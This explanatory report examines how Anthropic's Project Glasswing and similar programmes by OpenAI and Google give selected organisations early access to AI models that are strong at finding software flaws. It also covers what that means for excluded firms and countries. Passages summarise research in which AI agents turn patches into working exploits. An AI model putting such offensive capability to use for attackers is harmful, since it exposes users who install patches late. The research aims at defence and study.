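# Early access to powerful AI models by a few large US technology firms and what it means for other countries

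## What is restricted early access to an AI model, and who got it first?

Restricted early access is an arrangement in which an AI developer lets chosen organisations use a model before others can use it or an equally capable one. It became a question of security and foreign policy on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had given a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of mostly large US organisations. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model generally. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

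The chosen organisations had a head start because they could search their own products for such mistakes and repair them before attackers had an equally powerful tool. Most companies, banks and governments in other countries had no such tool, but many of them run the same American software and so benefit from some of the repairs.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone use the software in ways its owner did not allow. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls and known for strong security. The mistake had been in the code for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only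 the users who install it.

A software company's own staff find some of the flaws in its products. Outsiders find many more, often for a bug bounty, which the company pays for each valid report. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Project Glasswing from Queen Mary University of London, describes what usually happens next. The finder reports the flaw privately and gives the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a patch. Once someone has confirmed the flaw, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program reserves an identifier for it in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public record of known flaws. Large companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and Huawei issue the identifiers for their own products. The flaw's record becomes public at disclosure, usually together with the patch, and many companies hold their disclosures for fixed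 dates (once a month for Microsoft).

When a vulnerability is disclosed, users learn what to install, but attackers also learn where to look, so anyone slow to patch is exposed. A zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before it is disclosed, is worse for defenders because there is usually no patch to install. Anthropic uses the word more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, so its claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days refers to previously unknown flaws, not to attacks.

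### How a developer chooses its customers

The leading American models run on the developer's own computers or a cloud company's, and customers use them over the internet without ever holding a copy. A developer can therefore limit a model to certain accounts, which is impossible with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page calls Mythos Preview a "gated research preview". Approved organisations could use it through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but other customers of those clouds could not.

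Developers can also sell the same model with different limits for different customers. Commercial models have safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and a developer can loosen these for customers it has vetted. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this in a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a published flaw in a common web technology. When an ordinary user requests an exploit for the flaw, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system is affected. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit, which lets a security team test whether its patch works, but it still refuses to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users under stricter checks, also runs the exploit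 against a live server.

A more cautious method is to sell a model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Since August 2026, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a malicious user is less able to steer a model that returns only such results.

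### Project Glasswing

News of the model got out early. In March 2026 the magazine Fortune reported on it from company documents, including a draft blog post that Anthropic had made public by mistake. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies then fell by between 5 and 11 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...*

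The formal launch followed on 7 April under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic listed twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Mosk notes that other firms depend heavily on these organisations' products, from browsers and operating systems to cloud services and security products, which is a fair explanation of why Anthropic would start with them. A flaw in Windows or in Cisco's network equipment affects offices and ministries all over the world.

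More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the model. Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were foreign, or whether a company missing from the public list received it.

Participants were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. At the output price, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens. Many partners had already used the model for "several weeks" before the announcement. Mosk dates the start of their access to March, so their head start was longer than a count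 from the announcement would suggest.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because attackers could also use its skill at finding software flaws. The company reported that in a few weeks the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. It linked several flaws in the kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted defenders to start work first. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model. In the announcement, Anthropic also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

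These are a company's statements about its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supported the central point when it found Mythos Preview well ahead of earlier models at hacking exercises.

Membership grew in the following weeks. IBM (2026) announced on 19 May that it had joined and was repairing its own products and contributing fixes to open-source projects. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, again without publishing a list. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the size of the original group as roughly 50, which brings the total to about 200. The newcomers included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with little presence in the first group. Anthropic said it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and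 estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each newcomer also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

That test favours organisations with very many users. A national electricity company in a country of five million people could fall well short, however much the country depends on it. Anthropic applied the figure to most members, but not all, and wrote that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

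In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It said it had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. A week later it began selling the public a version of Mythos 5 called Claude Fable 5, which blocked most security work. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. An Anthropic manager told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative, even though this meant turning away some legitimate security work.

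Apart from an interruption in June, when the US government ordered a halt to access, the circle has kept widening. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams, and the result, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out, has three levels of access. All three include Claude Mythos 5.1. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes who can enter each:

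- The Defense level covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reported flaws can apply.
- The Red Team level adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them. Only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized level has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members move here, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

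### Who went without

Organisations outside the programme lacked the model for quite different reasons, and the differences matter for what any of them could do about it.

Chinese and Russian companies could not have joined on any terms. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, as Dawn reported in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Companies from these countries had still been using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, seven months before Glasswing, Anthropic extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). A Singapore firm with a majority owner in Beijing therefore cannot use any Claude model, including Mythos. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can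 compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Mosk lists Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky among the firms shut out throughout. The ban covers every Anthropic model and is older than Mythos, so it was not a judgement about Mythos's hacking ability.

Nearly all of the world's businesses, including American ones, broke no rule but were not on the list. Mosk identifies 26 large firms outside China that were not members at the launch, including nine security companies and five large banks. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate programme, but its announcement included no such route for other companies that wanted Mythos Preview. By early June, Axios reported, organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access, while the company was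 still working on a formal procedure and had given no date for it. Until that procedure arrived in October, firms in Jakarta, Warsaw and Ohio all had no published standard to meet, though the Ohio firms were at least in the same country as Anthropic and the officials it was consulting.

Independent researchers search other companies' software for flaws and earn part of their living from bug bounties. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside individuals and teams who were credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. They had to use public models, which block much of their work, while security staff at the companies that pay them had Mythos Preview. They waited six months, until the Defense level opened to researchers with a record of reported flaws. People without such a record still do not qualify as individual researchers.

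### OpenAI and Google

Other developers also choose to restrict their models, but they select users differently. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026 and added higher access levels a week after the Glasswing launch. Users at the top level received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), contrasted OpenAI's attempt to reach many defenders by verifying who they were with Anthropic's narrower release. According to OpenAI, the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May, was not meant to be much more capable than the publicly sold GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer security requests. Companies outside OpenAI's programme therefore lacked permission for certain tasks, while those outside Glasswing had no access to the stronger model.

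Google received early access from Anthropic and now grants it to others. In July 2026 it limited a security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had published no selection criteria. Google gave more detail in September, when it opened the Fairwind Program for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners worldwide, over three times as many as Glasswing had after its June expansion. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, Google checks each applicant's background, lets only partners' internal security teams use the models, and bars partners from sharing or reselling their access.

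On 28 October Google extended the method to its best general-purpose model. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called the new model the company's strongest, and Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, reported that it also led an independent ranking of all models. At first only selected security teams could use it. Fairwind partners were to follow in stages, and Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible", without giving a date or mentioning availability in the European Union, as Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. On 10 November, thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

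## How does early access change who finds and fixes a flaw first?

A flaw can sit in a program for decades, as one in OpenBSD did, and do no harm until somebody finds it. If a defender finds it first, users can have a patch before any attack, but if an attacker does, they may learn of the flaw only after a break-in. Early access makes the defender more likely to be first, mainly by speeding up the search. A better model shortens the steps after discovery less, because they depend more on people.

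### From discovery to installation

A better model helps most with discovery. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model. Anthropic reported this comparison in May 2026 and said that several Glasswing members were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Schneier (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Mozilla also had more than 100 developers on the work, so its figures reflect both a better model and a bigger effort.

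One person, pancake, maintains radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs, as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that by October, pancake had fixed every bug that an OpenAI security programme found early in the year. A free scan by Anthropic that month produced 372 more reports, and pancake spotted no false positives among them. But pancake gave much of the credit to the software around the model, which builds the program, runs it and tests each suspected flaw. Other companies can build that software without Mythos.

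Each finding is only a candidate until someone reproduces it, judges its severity and checks that nobody has already reported it. A queue builds up at this stage. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates in Anthropic's search of open-source software, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches. The company describes human review as the bottleneck.

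A critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and called this a "staggering failure". The two counts differ, but both are small compared with the number of reports. They cover only open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that they exclude flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and fixes in its own products. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about the companies that had early access.

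The reports also vary in value. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine still to assess. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

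After checking a flaw, the finder reports it privately. A company that searches its own code can pass the finding to a colleague, but an open-source maintainer may get hundreds of reports from strangers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), the company's free scanner now sends maintainers proposed fixes along with the reports but leaves more of the checking to them. The 372 reports on radare2 arrived in one email at 1 a.m., and the project's own rules call for fixing and publishing any known flaw within 24 hours.

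Someone must then write and test the patch, which took two weeks on average for the serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found. Models can help with this too. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, a speed Anthropic attributed largely to customers repairing their own code. Hard flaws still need skilled engineers. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and some passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Newer models have since replaced both, and six difficult cases don't show how well models handle routine repairs.

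If the patch is ready before the usual 90 days are up, the finder waits about 45 more days before publishing the flaw, to give users time to update. A phone may update itself overnight, but a hospital or power company first has to test the patch and schedule a time to take its systems down, and a better model at the software company doesn't shorten that delay.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. On average, they first exploited a flaw 63 days after its patch in 2018 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to figures from Google's threat researchers in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers used, and they predate Mythos. When attackers exploit a flaw before its patch, faster patching after disclosure comes too late to prevent the first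 attacks, and only a defender who finds the flaw earlier can prevent them.

### A simple model of the race

A little arithmetic shows how much a faster search is worth. Suppose that a defender finds any given flaw at a rate of d per month and attackers find it at a rate of a, independently of each other. A rate of 0.01 means about one chance in 100 each month. Whenever one side does find the flaw, the defender is first with probability d/(d + a). The chance that neither side has found it after T months is e^(−(d + a)T). The share of flaws that the defender finds first within T months is therefore:

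d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)T))

The rates below are invented. Attackers find flaws at a = 0.01, a firm with the new model at d = 0.05 and a firm without it at d = 0.01. After six months, 100 flaws in each firm's software would stand roughly like this:

| Flaws out of 100 after six months (rounded) | Firm with the model | Firm without it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm found it first | 25 | 6 |
| Attackers found it first | 5 | 6 |
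| Nobody has found it | 70 | 89 |

Compared with the other firm, the firm with the model finds more than four times as many flaws before attackers do, but attackers still find almost as many flaws in its software as in the other firm's. Most of the benefit comes later, because attackers who have improved cannot find the 25 flaws the firm has already removed.

If attackers get a similar model, raising a to 0.03, the equipped firm's chance of being first to find an undiscovered flaw falls from 83 to 62.5 per cent. The other firm's chance falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

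At the same rates, getting the model late does a firm much less harm than never getting it. Suppose a firm gets the model six months before attackers do. It would be first to about 69 flaws in 100. A firm that gets the model at the same time as attackers would be first to 61, and a firm that never gets it would be first to 28. A six-month delay therefore reduces the total by 8 flaws in 100, and permanent exclusion reduces it by 41. A twelve-month delay would reduce it by about 13. A foreign bank that waits six months is in a much better position than a Chinese company that Anthropic will not serve at all.

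This calculation treats the two searches as independent, but people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. By VulnCheck's count, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November, and Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. The calculation also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and that the rates stay constant, and it leaves out the new mistakes that programmers make every day. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so removing a quarter of the flaws would not necessarily prevent a quarter of break-ins. Most importantly, the calculation counts the defender as the winner as soon as the defender finds a flaw first, before anyone has written a patch.

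*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also models the later steps. In each one-week round, the defender and the attacker both try to complete one step. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is out. A panel of experts simulated by a language model estimated the chance of completing each step in a week with various AI models.

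By those estimates, if both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker has a working exploit after about 7 weeks on average, and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so the patch comes first. In the simulations, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone lowered it to 0.26. Faster patch-writing and testing affected the outcome most.

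The success rates are estimated rather than measured, and Landolt and colleagues do not treat the resulting durations as precise. Their model also has only one defender, who always gets early access, and it omits the queues shown on Anthropic's dashboard. It supports giving defenders an AI model before attackers, but it cannot show whether giving early access to 50 organisations is better than giving it to 5,000. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations with limited repair capacity and concludes that faster discovery is not enough by itself, because a backlog of known but unrepaired flaws leaves systems exposed.

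### Who benefits outside the chosen group

People can benefit from a patch without access to Mythos. When Microsoft repairs Windows or Google repairs Chrome, users in Nairobi get the same update as users in New York. The benefit spreads further through open-source software, where Anthropic has reported flaws in projects whose owners did not have to be Glasswing partners. The flaws include a serious one in DHIS2, a University of Oslo health information system that health ministries in dozens of poorer countries use, and others in open62541, a free component that lets industrial machines exchange data.

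The benefit extends only to shared code. Glasswing members search their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, but it searches closed software only with authorisation, under the policy in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Neither search covers a national payment system that a local contractor wrote for one central bank, or the software of an industrial controller that only one country's factories use. The owner of such software would have to ask someone who has access or get it directly. Getting it directly is harder in a small country because Anthropic prefers organisations with very many users.

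Even an institution that runs mostly American products has code of its own. A bank may receive every Windows patch and still have a flaw in the program that connects its branches to the payment system. If Windows becomes harder to attack, criminals have more reason to look at that program. A similar shift among independent researchers could help the bank, since Mosk found that they moved part of their search to companies without Mythos.

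### Why a patch also helps attackers

Once a patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw it fixed and work out how to attack anyone who still runs the old version. With closed software, they have only the compiled program, which lacks the names and comments that make code readable. Experts used to need days or weeks to compare two compiled versions.

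AI models now do much of this work. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents the old and patched versions of real programs, without source code or any description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, identified and triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and built a working exploit in 20. On a subset of 20 tasks, it built working exploits for five with the patched version and two without it. The conditions favoured an attacker, because the researchers could use models with their safeguards off and most of the programs lacked standard protections. With those protections on, Codex still succeeded in 2 of the 20 tasks where it had previously built an exploit.

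Open-source fixes are easier to study because the changed lines are public. Android phones run a version of Linux, but a Linux fix has to pass through Google and the phone's manufacturer before it reaches the user. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tested what attackers could do in the meantime. They had an agent, using only publicly available models, try to trigger 152 published Linux flaws from an ordinary Android app. It triggered 38 and turned 17 of those into exploits that gave the app complete control of the phone's system. A successful exploit took the agent a median of 14.3 hours and cost $321.

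The fixes took much longer to arrive. In cases where a patch reached Google's own Pixel phones during the study, the median delay was 181 days. This figure is based on only eight pairs of flaw and phone, and the attack works only if the victim first installs a malicious app. Even so, users cannot speed up an update that the manufacturer has not yet released.

A defender's discovery can therefore make things worse for someone who installs the patch late. At the invented rate of 0.01 a month, attackers would need more than eight years on average to find a particular flaw on their own, but once the patch is public they may need less than a day. The companies in Glasswing publish more patches because they have Mythos. Each patch protects those who install it promptly, but attackers can also learn about the flaw from it and use it against everyone else. Mosk found no sign by October that this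 had led to more attacks.

Every country has organisations that install fixes late. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe poorly funded organisations with old systems that face better-equipped attackers but cannot use AI defences. They argue that a whole country can end up in the same position if price, infrastructure or another government's export decision cuts its defenders off from the best models.

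### The Meltdown and Spectre precedent

Technology companies gave each other restricted advance notice of security flaws long before Mythos. In June 2017 Google's security researchers told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in the way modern processors work ahead to save time. Attackers could use the flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, to read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. Cloud companies were especially exposed because their customers share machines. Almost every computer and phone needed changes, so the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018 while they prepared patches.

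Those who knew included Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some of the main Linux developers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel also told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel did not tell the US government, and later explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. Most smaller cloud companies heard nothing either.

The secret came out early, partly because Linux developers work in public and outsiders noticed their large, hurried patches to the way the system protects its memory. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's processors had a serious flaw, and the companies published the details the next day.

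Amazon could announce immediately that it had already protected nearly all of its cloud servers. Companies without advance notice were only starting, and France's Scaleway and OVH joined the American company Packet in a shared chat group to work out what to do. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, were told in late December and released their patch in March. OpenBSD's developers had no notice and added their protection against Meltdown in late February. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that normally helps companies handle such reports, also had no advance notice. It first advised users to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates.

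Even after six months' notice, Intel released an update that made some computers restart without warning. On 22 January it asked customers to stop installing the update, so a few of those who had been told late avoided the problem. No large attack using either flaw is publicly known, and those left out mostly faced weeks of exposure and rushed work.

At a Senate hearing that July, lawmakers criticised Intel for telling Chinese companies before it told the US government. Intel had chosen whom to tell mainly by who made or ran the affected machines, so it told Lenovo and Alibaba. Anthropic's ownership rule bars both companies from Mythos, regardless of how many of the world's computers they make or run.

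## Did the firms with early access become more secure than the firms without it?

Chinese companies could not join Glasswing, so they offer a useful comparison for the firms that did. Mosk compared 267 Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba, with 13 Glasswing firms. After the launch, the Glasswing firms published far more flaws in their products than before, many of them dangerous, and Mosk detected no slowdown in repairs. This is good evidence that early access helps a firm find flaws, but much weaker evidence that the firm's products became harder to attack. Attackers used about as many of the firms' flaws as before, and nobody can count the flaws that remain.

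### How the comparison works

The 13 firms are IBM and the 12 launch partners, which include Anthropic. Comparing their flaw counts before and after the launch would be misleading, because public AI models were also improving and companies everywhere were looking harder for flaws. Comparing them with the Chinese firms only after the launch would be even more misleading, because before the launch the average Glasswing firm already published about 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one.

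Mosk used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Suppose that firms with the new model go from 30 flaws a month to 66, while firms without it go from 10 to 11, a rise of 10 per cent. If the first group's total would also have risen by 10 per cent without the model, it would have reached 33. The actual total of 66 is twice that.

Mosk did this for every firm in every month from October 2025 to September 2026. Without its error term, the equation is:

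log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access

N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products that month. The 1 is there because many firms had months with no published flaws, and zero has no logarithm. The firm term covers lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month term covers anything that affected all firms at once. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' counts grew than the other firms' counts.

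Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Chinese firms had their own AI tools, such as DeepSeek's models, so the estimate compares Mythos with weaker AI rather than with no AI.

The number of high-impact flaws, those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 per cent. The number of flaws that an attacker can use over a network without an account roughly doubled. AI tools are best at finding memory errors, because a crash confirms them, but mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, increased by about as much.

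The firms also don't seem to have raised their counts by publishing old reports they had been holding back. Most of those flaws would have had identifiers reserved long before, but the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own security teams accounted for about 4 published flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 after it, which is the most direct sign that the new model made a difference inside the companies.

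### Other explanations for the increase

Anthropic chose some of the richest technology companies in the world as partners, not a random sample of firms. Once they had joined, these companies could also hire more people, buy other AI tools and take the problem more seriously. No statistical method can fully separate the effect of early access from these other influences, but Mosk ran several checks. The table gives the main ones, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

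| Comparison | β | Change in disclosures | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main result) | 0.784 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a steady trend at Glasswing firms | 0.687 | +99% | +32% to +199% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | −0.034 | −3% | −21% to +18% |
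| 26 large firms outside China, until May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% | −5% to +107% |

Mosk tested an imaginary launch a year before the real one and found no effect. If the Glasswing firms had already been pulling away from the Chinese firms, Mosk would have found one.

Part of the gap between American and Chinese firms probably comes from the general ban on Claude in China rather than from Glasswing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allowed for this, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to 63 per cent, while the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 57 per cent from February onwards. Some of this earlier rise may still be due to Mythos, because the launch partners were already using it in March, which the calculation treats as a month without access.

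Thirteen firms is also a small number, and some provide little evidence. JPMorganChase published no flaws in the period, and CrowdStrike published almost none. But the estimate stays between 0.691 and 0.872 when any single firm is left out. Mosk also recalculated the uncertainty in a dozen ways, several designed for studies with few treated firms, and only one produced a range that includes zero.

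Chinese law could also distort the comparison. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. These rules keep Chinese counts consistently low, which doesn't affect a comparison of changes. But if the rules were tightened around April 2026, the comparison would be distorted because Chinese disclosures would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI.

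Mosk found no sign of one. Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before it, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. But any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would not appear in public data. The Chinese counts also depend heavily on VulDB, an independent database that issues 44 per cent of the CVE identifiers for Chinese firms. VulDB issued 172 for Chinese products in April but only 18 in July, and the number recovered in August. Such a dip makes the Glasswing firms look better by comparison, whatever model they use.

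Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but they add almost no evidence because few publish their flaws as CVEs. The study counted 10 flaws across its nine Russian firms over the year.

### The comparison with other large firms

The comparison with China is of limited use to US allies. A bank in Tokyo or a carmaker in Stuttgart can buy the public Claude models and many other American AI tools, and could hope to join Glasswing later. These firms need to know how much security they lose by having the other tools but not Mythos.

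Mosk's comparison with 26 large firms outside China comes closer to answering this, but its result is much weaker. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40 per cent relative to this group, with a range that includes no effect. Another test, based only on differences among the Glasswing firms, does find the increase statistically significant. The comparison with the 26 firms stops in May because some of them may have gained access in the June expansion, which leaves only two months of data after the launch. The short period is probably one reason the estimate is smaller, since the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller in those months than later in the summer.

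The 26 firms are also nearly all American, with at least 23 headquartered in the United States. The study's appendix lists Oracle, Adobe, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Meta, Salesforce, Cloudflare and five Wall Street banks, among others. SAP is German and Check Point is Israeli. Samsung and Siemens are not in the group.

Mosk's study compares chosen American firms with Chinese firms and with other American firms, so it provides no evidence of a gap between the United States and its allies. Mosk concludes that restricted release creates an asymmetry between firms in different countries, and the study supports this for China, as far as disclosures can show. Extending the conclusion to Europe, Japan or South Korea would require comparing the Glasswing firms with many large firms from those places that had no access.

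Some of the 26 firms that Mosk counts as lacking access may have had Mythos from the start, as members that Anthropic did not name. Cloudflare is in this group, but Anthropic's May update cited it as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. If others in the group also had the model, the true effect of access is larger than 40 per cent.

Individual firms' figures show how uneven the increase was. These are average numbers of published flaws per month from the same appendix, rounded:

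| Firm | Group in the study | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Oracle | Large non-Chinese | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Large non-Chinese | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| SAP | Large non-Chinese | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |
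| Lenovo | Chinese | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Google and Microsoft account for about 70 per cent of the Glasswing firms' total increase in published flaws by the summer. Oracle, which was not a named partner, eventually published more flaws than either. In its update, Anthropic praised Oracle for finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before but did not name the model Oracle used. SAP, a large German company, had only a small increase. It may have fallen behind or had fewer flaws to find, and one firm's figures are not enough to tell which.

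### Did attacks become less common?

Finding flaws is useful only if it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. To test this, Mosk used two public catalogues of flaws that attackers have exploited, one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the other by the security company VulnCheck.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share of flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70 per cent.

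The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, so these figures do not show that the firms prevented attacks. The share fell because the total number of published flaws rose. Before the launch, the total was about 340 a month, and 6.5 is 1.9 per cent of that. If the total rises by two thirds, to about 570, the same 6.5 flaws make up only 1.1 per cent. Mosk calls this dilution. It happens almost automatically when a firm scans its own code, because a scan mostly finds flaws that nobody is exploiting, whereas many zero-days are discovered only when someone notices an attack.

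The lower share therefore shows that attackers had not been using most of the extra flaws, but not that finding them prevented any attacks.

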